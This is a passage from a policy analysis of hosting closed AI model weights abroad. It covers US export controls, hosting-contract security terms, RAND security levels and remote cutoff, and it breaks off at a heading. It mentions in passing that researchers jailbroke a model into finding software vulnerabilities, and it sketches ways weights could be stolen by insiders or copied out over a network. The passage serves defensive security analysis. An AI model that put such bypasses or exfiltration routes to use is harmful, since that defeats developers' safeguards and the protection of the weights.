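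Sharing sites would reduce the number of copies without any new technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises states without a frontier developer to seek control over inference, which would normally mean more hosting sites, but it also recommends pooling capacity within regions. If the ten countries in the example shared two sites, the developer would store 12 copies instead of 120. If each site had a 1 percent chance of theft per year, the combined risk would be about 2 percent, even if the risks at the two sites were independent. But the ten governments would have to agree on who runs the sites and whose law applies there.

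## Conditions that exporting governments set on models and chips held abroad

A developer's home state can require a licence before model weights leave the country, so the developer and the host state cannot settle the terms of a local copy entirely between themselves. In January 2025 the United States adopted such a requirement for the most advanced closed models, with security conditions attached. It never enforced the requirement and formally removed it in November 2026. American rules now cover in detail the chips that a foreign copy would run on, but contain very little about the copy itself.

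### How export law applies to weights

Most American controls on commercial technology are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces. The regulations cover three kinds of movement:

- An export sends an item out of the United States. A developer that copies controlled weights from Texas to a server in Frankfurt exports them, although no physical object crosses the border.
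- A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, for example when the developer copies the same file from Frankfurt to Abu Dhabi.
- An in-country transfer gives an item to a new user, or puts it to a new use, within one foreign country. If an American cloud company in Germany handed the weights to a German operator, that would be a transfer even if the file stayed in the same building.

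The home state can therefore retain authority over a copy after it arrives abroad. Whether moving an item requires a licence depends on its class, destination, recipient and intended use. An item with no specific class can go to most countries without a licence, although embargoes and bans on certain recipients and uses still apply.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated shipping software abroad, or letting people abroad download it, as an export. The bureau has not treated remote use of software, such as an AI model, on an American server as an export, as long as the foreign user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. In 2009 the bureau also concluded that renting out computing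 power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014.

Local-processing rules can turn remote use of a model into an export. A ministry in Warsaw can send requests to a model in Virginia without the model being exported. If Polish law required local processing, the developer would have to copy the weights to Poland, and the United States could then require a licence.

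### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, created an export control classification for model weights, 4E091. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, except open-weight models. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, so 20,000 of them would take about five months to reach the threshold. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the control also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A French developer that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed an American licence to install it in Brazil.

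The bureau had already made much of the current argument about local copies. It wrote that sending an advanced model to any foreign destination increases the risk of theft, even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. It warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". "Instantaneously" is an exaggeration for a file of a terabyte or more, but stolen weights can indeed be copied. The bureau also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service, so it controlled the physical location of the weights and left access through apps and APIs unrestricted.

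The framework required a licence to send the weights to anyone in any country, and then made exceptions. In effect it sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen partners could receive chips and weights without individual licences. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The European ones were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland.
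- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau kept the strict chip controls they already faced. The bureau wanted to keep the most advanced models away from them.
- All other countries, among them India, Singapore, Poland and the UAE, could receive small numbers of chips under an exception and larger numbers up to a national allocation. Companies that agreed to verifiable security measures could get more. Weights needed a licence.

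The exception for partners depended on ownership as well as location. A company in France qualified only if it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in the United States or a partner country, so the operator of a data centre in Marseille would not have qualified if it had an Emirati parent. This requirement partly addressed concerns about a new operator's staff and legal obligations, which a list of countries alone would not address.

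The list also split the EU, since only ten of its 27 members were on it. Under the exception, a developer could have served the whole EU from one site in Sweden, but it would have needed permission for 17 sites if it had put one in every member state.

Where a licence was required, officials would have considered the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to have the most advanced American weights stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". The framework built on an October 2024 scheme that let approved foreign data centres, called validated end users, receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Under that scheme, the host country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily,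 2024). The framework added baseline security duties for these data centres, with a start date of 15 January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the framework before then, so there is no record of how well its security conditions would have worked.

### What survived the rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would rescind the framework. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records that the bureau also told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement without giving a date. Industry and several allied governments had objected to the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access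 and Advanced IC* (2026). The formal rescission took another 18 months, during which the licence requirement for weights stayed in the regulations but companies could ignore it.

Older controls on chips stayed in force. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips were going. The framework had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and some exporters could have assumed that it had lapsed with the rest. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that the requirement still applied, so exporters needed a licence to supply, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*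 (2026) adds that data centres which had already received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

Even without a general rule for weights, the US government could restrict particular models. During 2026 it imposed and later lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, as Gahntz (2026) notes in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*.

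### The chip rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It responds to a gap in the bureau's old position on cloud computing, which let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips rent them in another country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The restriction applies to data centres anywhere, although some press coverage, including Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), described it as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

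Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H100 chips would reach it, a small fraction of the number in a large AI data centre. Capacity at linked sites counts towards the same total. The restriction also covers changes after delivery, so a data centre in Jakarta that received its chips lawfully would need a licence before renting more than the threshold to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

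A separate part requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. AWS could therefore add chips to its Singapore region without a licence, but a Singaporean company building its own data centre would need one.

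This exemption probably affects closed models more than any other part of the rule does. A model has to run where the chips are, and in these five countries American operators can now get chips more easily than local ones can. As a result, fewer new organisations handle the developer's weights, but a government that wants a domestic company to run the model faces an extra obstacle. The effect on models looks incidental, because the bureau justifies the requirement by the risk of chips being diverted and does not mention model theft.

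The main change for model weights is that the rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Framework. Morrison Foerster confirm that this includes class 4E091. The new measures in the bureau's summary concern chips, data centres and chip factories. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise describes a rule about "chips and servers". (An executive order led "super intelligence", or SI, to replace "artificial intelligence" in official American usage during 2026.) The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

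The bureau's method could still be useful for protecting weights. It put a condition on the hardware, which has to physically cross a border, and kept that condition in force if the hardware's use later changed, instead of trying to redefine remote computing as an export. A chip licence could similarly require a foreign data centre to meet a security standard before it hosts a closed frontier model. A customer would find that harder to evade than a control on a file, at least while the leading models need American chips.

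### The partnership with Qatar

The November rule also restored older licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states. Four days after the rule took effect, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced a negotiated agreement to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, one of those states, through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

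According to the department, the deal has "rigorous security requirements" that cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The announcement contains no term on model weights, but some of the requirements would protect them anyway. Restricting physical access to the chips also restricts access to models stored beside them, and limits on remote access make it harder to copy a file out. Identity checks on customers protect weights less, because they are meant to stop banned companies from renting the chips and would not stop an administrator at the site from copying a model.

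The division of the chips between QAI and American-run data centres also affects the risk of theft. The whole allocation could run about 4,700 replicas of a model the size of Kimi K3, at 64 chips per replica, but the number of replicas has little effect on that risk. An American developer that put its weights in a QAI data centre would be trusting a state company's staff and keys. In an American-run data centre, it could use a cloud company it already knows, though Qatar would still control the territory. As far as the announcement shows, the deal leaves this choice to the developer.

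### The American AI Exports Program

Washington also sets conditions through export promotion, because companies that want its help have to accept its terms. The main example is the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply between April and June 2026. Each group had to offer a complete package in five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security for the models, and applications. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described the product as a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" when launching the call.

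The programme received 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 successful consortia, as Stan reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). American diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign buyers as a list of options. The companies can get introductions to governments, priority review of export licences and referrals for federal finance, but the programme does not guarantee them a licence or a loan.

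Several of the conditions concern models. For a closed model, the company that owns the intellectual property must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled, and no company from a "country of concern", such as China, may hold a controlling stake. An open-weight model from another country can qualify if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it, but Chinese open-weight models cannot. These conditions limit whose models can be in the package but do not restrict where the weights go after a sale.

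The security layer comes closer, because applicants had to describe how they would secure the software and AI systems in the package and which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, they would meet. The International Trade Administration gave two publications from NIST, the US standards institute, as examples. One of them, Special Publication 800-53B, sets out low, moderate and high levels of protection for government computer systems, but the call does not specify a level. The programme's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, describes the security layer as components that support the "integrity" of models, data and infrastructure. Strictly speaking, integrity means that nobody has tampered with a model, whereas theft is a failure of confidentiality. The NIST standards cover both, so a careful consortium would probably protect the weights. But the call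 does not restrict where closed weights may be stored, who may hold them or how many copies a buyer may have, and it does not require that the developer be able to withdraw them.

Applicants had to explain which companies would build, own and operate the package. Officials decide case by case what is in the national interest, so they could use that information to favour packages that keep weights with an American operator, but they could equally approve packages that do not.

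Even the security layer is not compulsory for every sale. In the second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, a group of companies can seek support for a single deal and, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, needs to offer only the layers that the deal requires, rather than all five. A developer could plausibly install a model in a foreign ministry's existing data centre and leave security to the ministry, unless officials insisted otherwise.

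The following table compares the measures.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Terms on chips | Terms on closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 | Licence for every country, with exceptions | Licence for every country above 10^26 training operations, with exceptions and security conditions |
| Headquarters rule of 2023 | In force | Licence for companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | None |
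| Chip rule of November 2026 | In force, open for comment | Licence for data centres that rent significant capacity to such companies, and for five more countries | Removes class 4E091 |
| Qatar partnership | Announced in November 2026 | Up to 300,000, with limits on access and checks on customers | None in the announcement |
| American AI Exports Program | 33 consortia chosen | At least 51 percent American content expected | American ownership of the model; general security measures; nothing on where the weights are stored or who holds them |

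### The dispute over the programme

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wanted the programme to favour cloud services run by American companies, especially in countries that are not close allies. In its advice to the Commerce Department, it argued that an American operator can check who its customers are, record how they use the chips, and cut them off if necessary, whereas a country that buys the chips outright can do as it likes with them. IFP added that cloud services are quicker to set up, bring in continuing revenue, and give Chinese competitors less opportunity to sell software that runs on American hardware.

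IFP's argument is mostly about chips, but it applies at least as strongly to weights, because a thief can copy a model without limit, while a missing chip can serve only one user at a time and eventually wears out. IFP is also unusual in mentioning weights directly. It recommended that Commerce set baseline security measures for large packages, partly to protect "frontier model weights" hosted abroad, and that companies meeting them get faster licences. The final call for proposals is vaguer. Cloud services are eligible but have no formal priority over hardware sales.

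IFP proposed making American operation acceptable to host states by combining in-country data centres with confidential computing, which would hide customers' data from the operator. It argued that having American-run AI capacity on their own soil would satisfy most countries' main demands, since only 33 countries had any public AI cloud capacity in mid-2025. That is plausible for a government concerned about privacy, but one that fears being cut off will worry about the power to revoke access, which IFP counts as a security benefit. IFP's own advice is not entirely consistent on this point, because for smaller markets it recommended "AI in a box", hardware and software that government agencies could run without any outside connection and that nobody could switch off from Washington.

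Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The choice also affects security. If Washington helps only with sales that would happen regardless, a developer loses little by refusing its conditions, so officials have little power to demand strict protection for model weights. They would have more power where a deal depends on federal finance or a licence that is hard to get.

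Gahntz, who writes for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, also doubts that companies need the programme. From a European point of view, Gahntz suggests, the administration may have no coherent plan and be leaving the strategy to industry, or the programme may be an aggressive instrument of trade policy that deepens other countries' dependence. The United States might, for example, offer restricted technology only to countries that buy American products in every layer. Gahntz thinks both interpretations are partly right and expects the programme to focus less on Europe than on countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already strong.

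European companies could take part, but only with the US Commerce Department's approval. In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or hardware in its own country. Mistral could therefore provide the model in a package for France, without importing secret American weights. The department decides who qualifies and has published no scoring system, and Gahntz warns that so much discretion invites favouritism. A European government would also be relying on the department's judgement for a package it wanted partly to reduce its reliance on foreign governments.

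### Chinese controls

China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms and several speech and interactive-interface technologies to its catalogue of items that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Those entries do not mention the weights of language models, although officials might interpret the one on interactive interfaces broadly enough to include them. So far, Chinese developers have been able to publish the weights of models as large as Kimi K3, and a government abroad that downloads them needs no further permission from Beijing. Export licences would matter more if Chinese developers began to keep the weights of their best models secret and sell local installations, as American companies do.

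## Security terms set by developers and cloud operators

American export rules now contain very little about closed weights, so the protection of a copy held abroad depends mostly on a contract. Suppose a developer agrees to install a model for the Polish government in a Warsaw data centre that a Polish company runs. The developer, the operator and the government have to agree on physical access, staff, encryption keys, outgoing traffic, logs, software updates, inspection, breach notice and erasure.

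### The terms of a hosting agreement

Physical access can undermine most of the other protections. A technician alone with the machines could copy the weights to a drive or plant a device, and RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, proposes windowless rooms with interlocking doors, where two cleared people must be present at all times.

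Vetting protects against staff whom a criminal group or spy agency has bribed, blackmailed or planted. Poland may insist that staff be Polish citizens so that no foreign state can give them orders, while the developer may worry that Polish intelligence can. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest clearance. In Warsaw, the developer could employ the custodian and the operator could employ the second person, so neither could copy the weights alone. The draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough without government help. At a foreign site, that help might have to come from the host government, one of the parties the developer is guarding against.

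Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. Poland will want to hold the keys to its own data, and the developer will want to hold the key to the weights. The developer's demand is harder to meet because the machines need its key whenever they load the model. If a server in America releases the key at each restart, a thief who takes the disks cannot read the weights, but the model cannot restart during a dispute or after a cable break. Keeping the key in Warsaw avoids that problem, but the operator may then be able to read the weights.

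Limiting outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights over the network, and it is practical because answers are tiny compared with weights. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a link capped at 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, ignoring overheads. That is enough for some 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, sending out a weight file the size of Kimi K3's would take 144 days, even if the thief had the whole link. A site with 60,000 simultaneous users would need a link 100 times as fast, which would cut that time to 35 hours. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits an excellent defence, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

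The contract could require that the developer receive logs of who opened the weights file and when, but that logs of requests stay in Poland because they contain citizens' data. The developer could then look for signs of theft without seeing data such as tax returns, but it could not tell whether an official was using the model to plan a cyberattack.

Software updates close security holes but can introduce new ones. Poland might fear a back door in an update from abroad, while the developer might fear that a slow operator will leave a known flaw open. RAND gives the example of the SamSam ransomware, which criminals used between 2015 and 2018 to exploit flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. As a compromise, the developer could sign each update, and the operator could test it and install it by a deadline.

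Inspection lets the developer check whether the operator is keeping to the other terms. RAND's stricter levels include attempts by outside experts to break in, both physically and digitally. Scher and Thiergart, writing about treaties, argue that physical inspection can often replace technical checks that do not exist yet. But a host state would have to admit foreign inspectors to a building it may regard as secret. Standard procedures are also missing. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems among the ten most important priorities in AI security.

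A breach notice gives the developer time to change keys at other sites and governments time to prepare for misuse, though it cannot recover the stolen weights. The requirement fails in the worst case, when the host state's own agency took the weights, because that state has no reason to report the theft.

When the contract ends, the operator erases every stored copy of the weights, including backups, and certifies that it has done so. If the weights are encrypted, destroying every copy of the key has the same effect. But no certificate can prove that nobody made another copy beforehand.

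### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study provides a common scale for these terms. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A cloud company's ordinary data centre; access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded site; weights kept only on servers; managed encryption keys |
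| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; searches for planted devices |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND says on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, also needs protection. A developer with level 3 security at home and level 2 in Warsaw therefore has only level 2 protection for any model it keeps in both places.

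The table does not show how much RAND's experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Twenty foreign sites with only three such people each would have 60 in total.

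RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible", and developers still seem to be well short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to level 3. Outsiders cannot easily check this because companies' actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", as the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting weights, pointed out.

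Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. IFP has published a proposal for a national "sprint" towards the same level, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

Even if these efforts succeed, they may do little to secure foreign copies. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. It supports training, research and internal use, and has no connection to outside networks, so customers could not reach a model on it over the internet. A developer would have to secure the copies it sells access to separately, perhaps in the purpose-built inference data centres that RAND has since proposed.

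A level 3 site in Warsaw is therefore not built to withstand a leading intelligence agency, and the host state may have one.

### Whether developers' commitments cover foreign sites

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 is Anthropic's own set of security measures and safeguards against misuse, and is not the same as RAND's level 3. The commitment has no territorial limit, but it does not mention weights held by partners. The closest provision makes an Anthropic officer responsible for "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy".

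Earlier versions of the policy explicitly required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", but the current version omits that clause. Jason Clinton said in 2025 that Anthropic applies the same standard in every cloud, which suggests that the protections do extend to partners. However, Anthropic could abandon an employee's public comment more easily than a published commitment.

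The larger gap concerns which attackers the protections are meant to stop. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing traffic, aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. A Warsaw technician recruited by an intelligence service would seem to fall into the second group, if Anthropic counts a partner's staff as insiders. Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model, a justification that weakens with each new operator.

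Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as helping experts design new biological weapons. But it says it "cannot commit" to following this recommendation alone.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers more plainly to the company's own systems. Google protects weights with "Google's common security infrastructure" and tests "security infrastructure at Google". The framework has no clause on partner-run or foreign sites.

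Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. Google accepts that powerful states might want a model skilled at cyberattacks, but it considers the cost of higher security "likely not warranted". It recommends levels 3 and 4 only for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. It can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

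These gaps matter because Google sells Gemini for disconnected installation in customers' own buildings. The extra measures at level 2+ may include background checks and a round-the-clock response team. Google can provide both in its own data centres, but in a ministry's server room they would depend largely on the ministry.

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and since updated. RAND cited the original alongside Anthropic's policy and noted that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans. The other evidence about OpenAI's foreign sites is indirect. OpenAI offers older models in the UAE than in Europe, which would limit the damage from a theft there, whatever the reason for the delay. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, but his contribution does not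 commit the company to anything. A German or Emirati official could not learn from either fact what standard the local copy has to meet.

### Connected, partner-run and disconnected sites

The nine terms work differently depending on who runs the machines and whether a network link remains. The table shows what each arrangement would normally allow, although contracts may differ.

| Term | Foreign company's connected site | Partner-run site with a link | Disconnected site |
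|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Foreign company controls entry | Partner controls entry | Customer controls entry |
| Staff | Foreign company vets them | Partner vets them, often under host-state rules | Customer or host state vets them |
| Key to the weights | Developer or cloud company holds it | Partner holds it, or developer releases it remotely | Must be available on site |
| Outgoing traffic | Foreign company sets and monitors the limit | Partner sets the limit; developer may monitor it | No outside network, but drives can leave the building |
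| Access logs | Developer or cloud company reads them at once | Partner can send copies to the developer | Stay on site until someone inspects them |
| Updates | Foreign company installs them quickly | Partner tests and installs them | Staff carry them in on physical media |
| Inspection | Routine | As the contract allows | Only if the customer admits inspectors |
| Breach notice | Foreign company can detect a breach itself | Partner reports; developer may see warning signs | Depends on the customer |
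| Erasure | Foreign company deletes the files | Partner certifies it | Customer certifies it |

Without a link to the system, a developer abroad cannot monitor traffic, read logs in real time or detect a breach. The contract still applies, but the developer will rarely find out if the customer breaks it. If the customer is a foreign government, the developer also needs a court that is willing and able to enforce the terms. The developer has to trust the customer to report breaches and erase its copy of the model, and has only slightly more assurance that the customer will install updates on time.

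The developer still has some leverage for as long as the customer wants the next version of the model. It could install a sealed device that records access to the weights, and send inspectors to read those records before supplying the new version.

Disconnection also improves security. RAND requires an isolated network at level 5 because it leaves attackers abroad with no direct online route to the weights. A disconnected ministry may therefore protect a model well against criminals and third countries but give the developer almost no protection against the host state.

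Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust the host by keeping weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that uses them. But Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks, which a host is best placed to carry out.

### War and broken relations

War tests these terms in ways the contracts may not cover. Iran launched drone strikes on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking the country. More than six months later, damaged AWS sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

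On 15 September AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" one of its three availability zones in the UAE, each a group of data centres with its own power and network. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss of customer data in both countries as permanent.

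Iran claimed greater damage in July, when its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran is a party to the war, and AWS's account of the damage does not confirm that claim.

In the UAE, customers with a second copy in another zone could keep their data. In Bahrain, copies in other zones gave less protection because several zones were damaged. A second site in the same small country may therefore add to the risk of theft without keeping the service running in a war. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that AWS customers had to move their work to other regions. A customer bound by a strict local-processing rule could not lawfully do that unless its government had approved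 a fallback country.

Losing a foreign copy of its weights in a strike is less serious for a developer than losing customer data, because the developer has the original at home. The greater danger is theft afterwards, when the cameras may have no power, the guards may have left, and rescue crews and contractors need to enter. Weights on undamaged disks survive a power failure, so the hosting agreement should specify who recovers the disks, and the decryption key should be kept in a different building.

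An invading army could take a site intact, and RAND lists armed break-ins and military takeover among the ways to steal weights. A host that expects an invasion would want spare copies abroad and a key on site to keep the model working, while the developer would want someone to destroy the key before the soldiers arrive. The parties could at least agree in advance on who gives the order to destroy the key and what staff should do if they cannot reach that person.

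Relations can also break down without fighting, and the host state could then order the operator to keep the model running, turn inspectors away or hand over the disks. A foreign cloud company might withdraw its staff, but a Polish operator in Warsaw could hardly refuse its own government. Custody of the key would then probably protect the weights better than any contract clause.

The war may also affect where developers put new copies. OpenAI was due to be the first tenant of the large campus in Abu Dhabi, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. The strikes may not be the reason.

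### Published and secret terms

The published terms are mostly general policies: Anthropic's and Google's commitments, a few examples of Anthropic's controls, and the broad security requirements in government deals such as Qatar's. Contracts for particular sites are generally secret, so outsiders do not know who holds the key to the weights at a given foreign site, how the operator vets its staff, or whether the developer may inspect the building.

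Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since knowing the traffic limit or the guards' routine would help an attacker. A developer would reveal much less by publishing the minimum RAND security level it requires of its hosts, or whether an independent inspector has visited them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports could supply some of this information. The company has committed to publishing one every three to six months that describes its security measures. But it may remove details about "organizations with whom we work", which could include the hosts. Outside reviewers would see a nearly complete version, but Anthropic is required to arrange a full review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

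## The host state's fear of being cut off

A hosting agreement protects the developer against theft, but the host state fears remote cutoff, which means losing access to a model because of a decision made abroad, usually by the supplier or the government that regulates it. This worry was mostly theoretical until 12 June 2026, when two of the world's most capable models went offline everywhere within hours of a letter from the US government. Politicians in several countries concluded that they needed AI under their own control. Hosting a foreign model locally is one way to pursue that, though most kinds of local hosting would not have helped in June.

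### How a cutoff can happen

The ways of cutting off a customer differ mainly in how quickly they work:

- Blocked account: the supplier disables the login of one official or organisation. This takes minutes, and other customers notice nothing.
- Shut-down service: the supplier stops running the model for a whole country, or for everyone.
- Withheld keys: the supplier stops releasing the key to the weights, and the model fails at the next restart.
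- No more updates: the installed model keeps working but goes out of date.
- No spare chips: the site loses capacity as its hardware fails.

The last of these is very slow. Suppose a ministry has 640 chips in ten groups of 64, with each group running one replica, and assume that 5 percent of the chips fail each year. If technicians move working chips between groups, the ministry would still have eight complete groups after four years. By then, users would probably mind the model's age more than the lost capacity.

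A legal order to the supplier, such as a sanction or an export control, can trigger any of these, and the supplier must comply whatever its contract with the customer promises. A supplier can also act for its own reasons, such as dropping an unprofitable product, or it can fail as a business. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier developers borrow and raise money far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' continued confidence.

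### The prosecutor's email account

The best-known case before 2026 involved the email account of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

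Microsoft's version is narrower. The company said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and its president, Brad Smith, said in June that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Microsoft's wording leaves unclear whether the company or the court disabled the official's account. Either way, the cause was an American sanction, and a Dutch data centre would have made no difference. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

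### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that made the model identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report.

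The administration and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

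Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A US billing address does not show that the user is a citizen, and one company's account may have users of many nationalities. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said its other models would not be affected and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions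 of people" over one narrow jailbreak.

### Legal basis and stated reason

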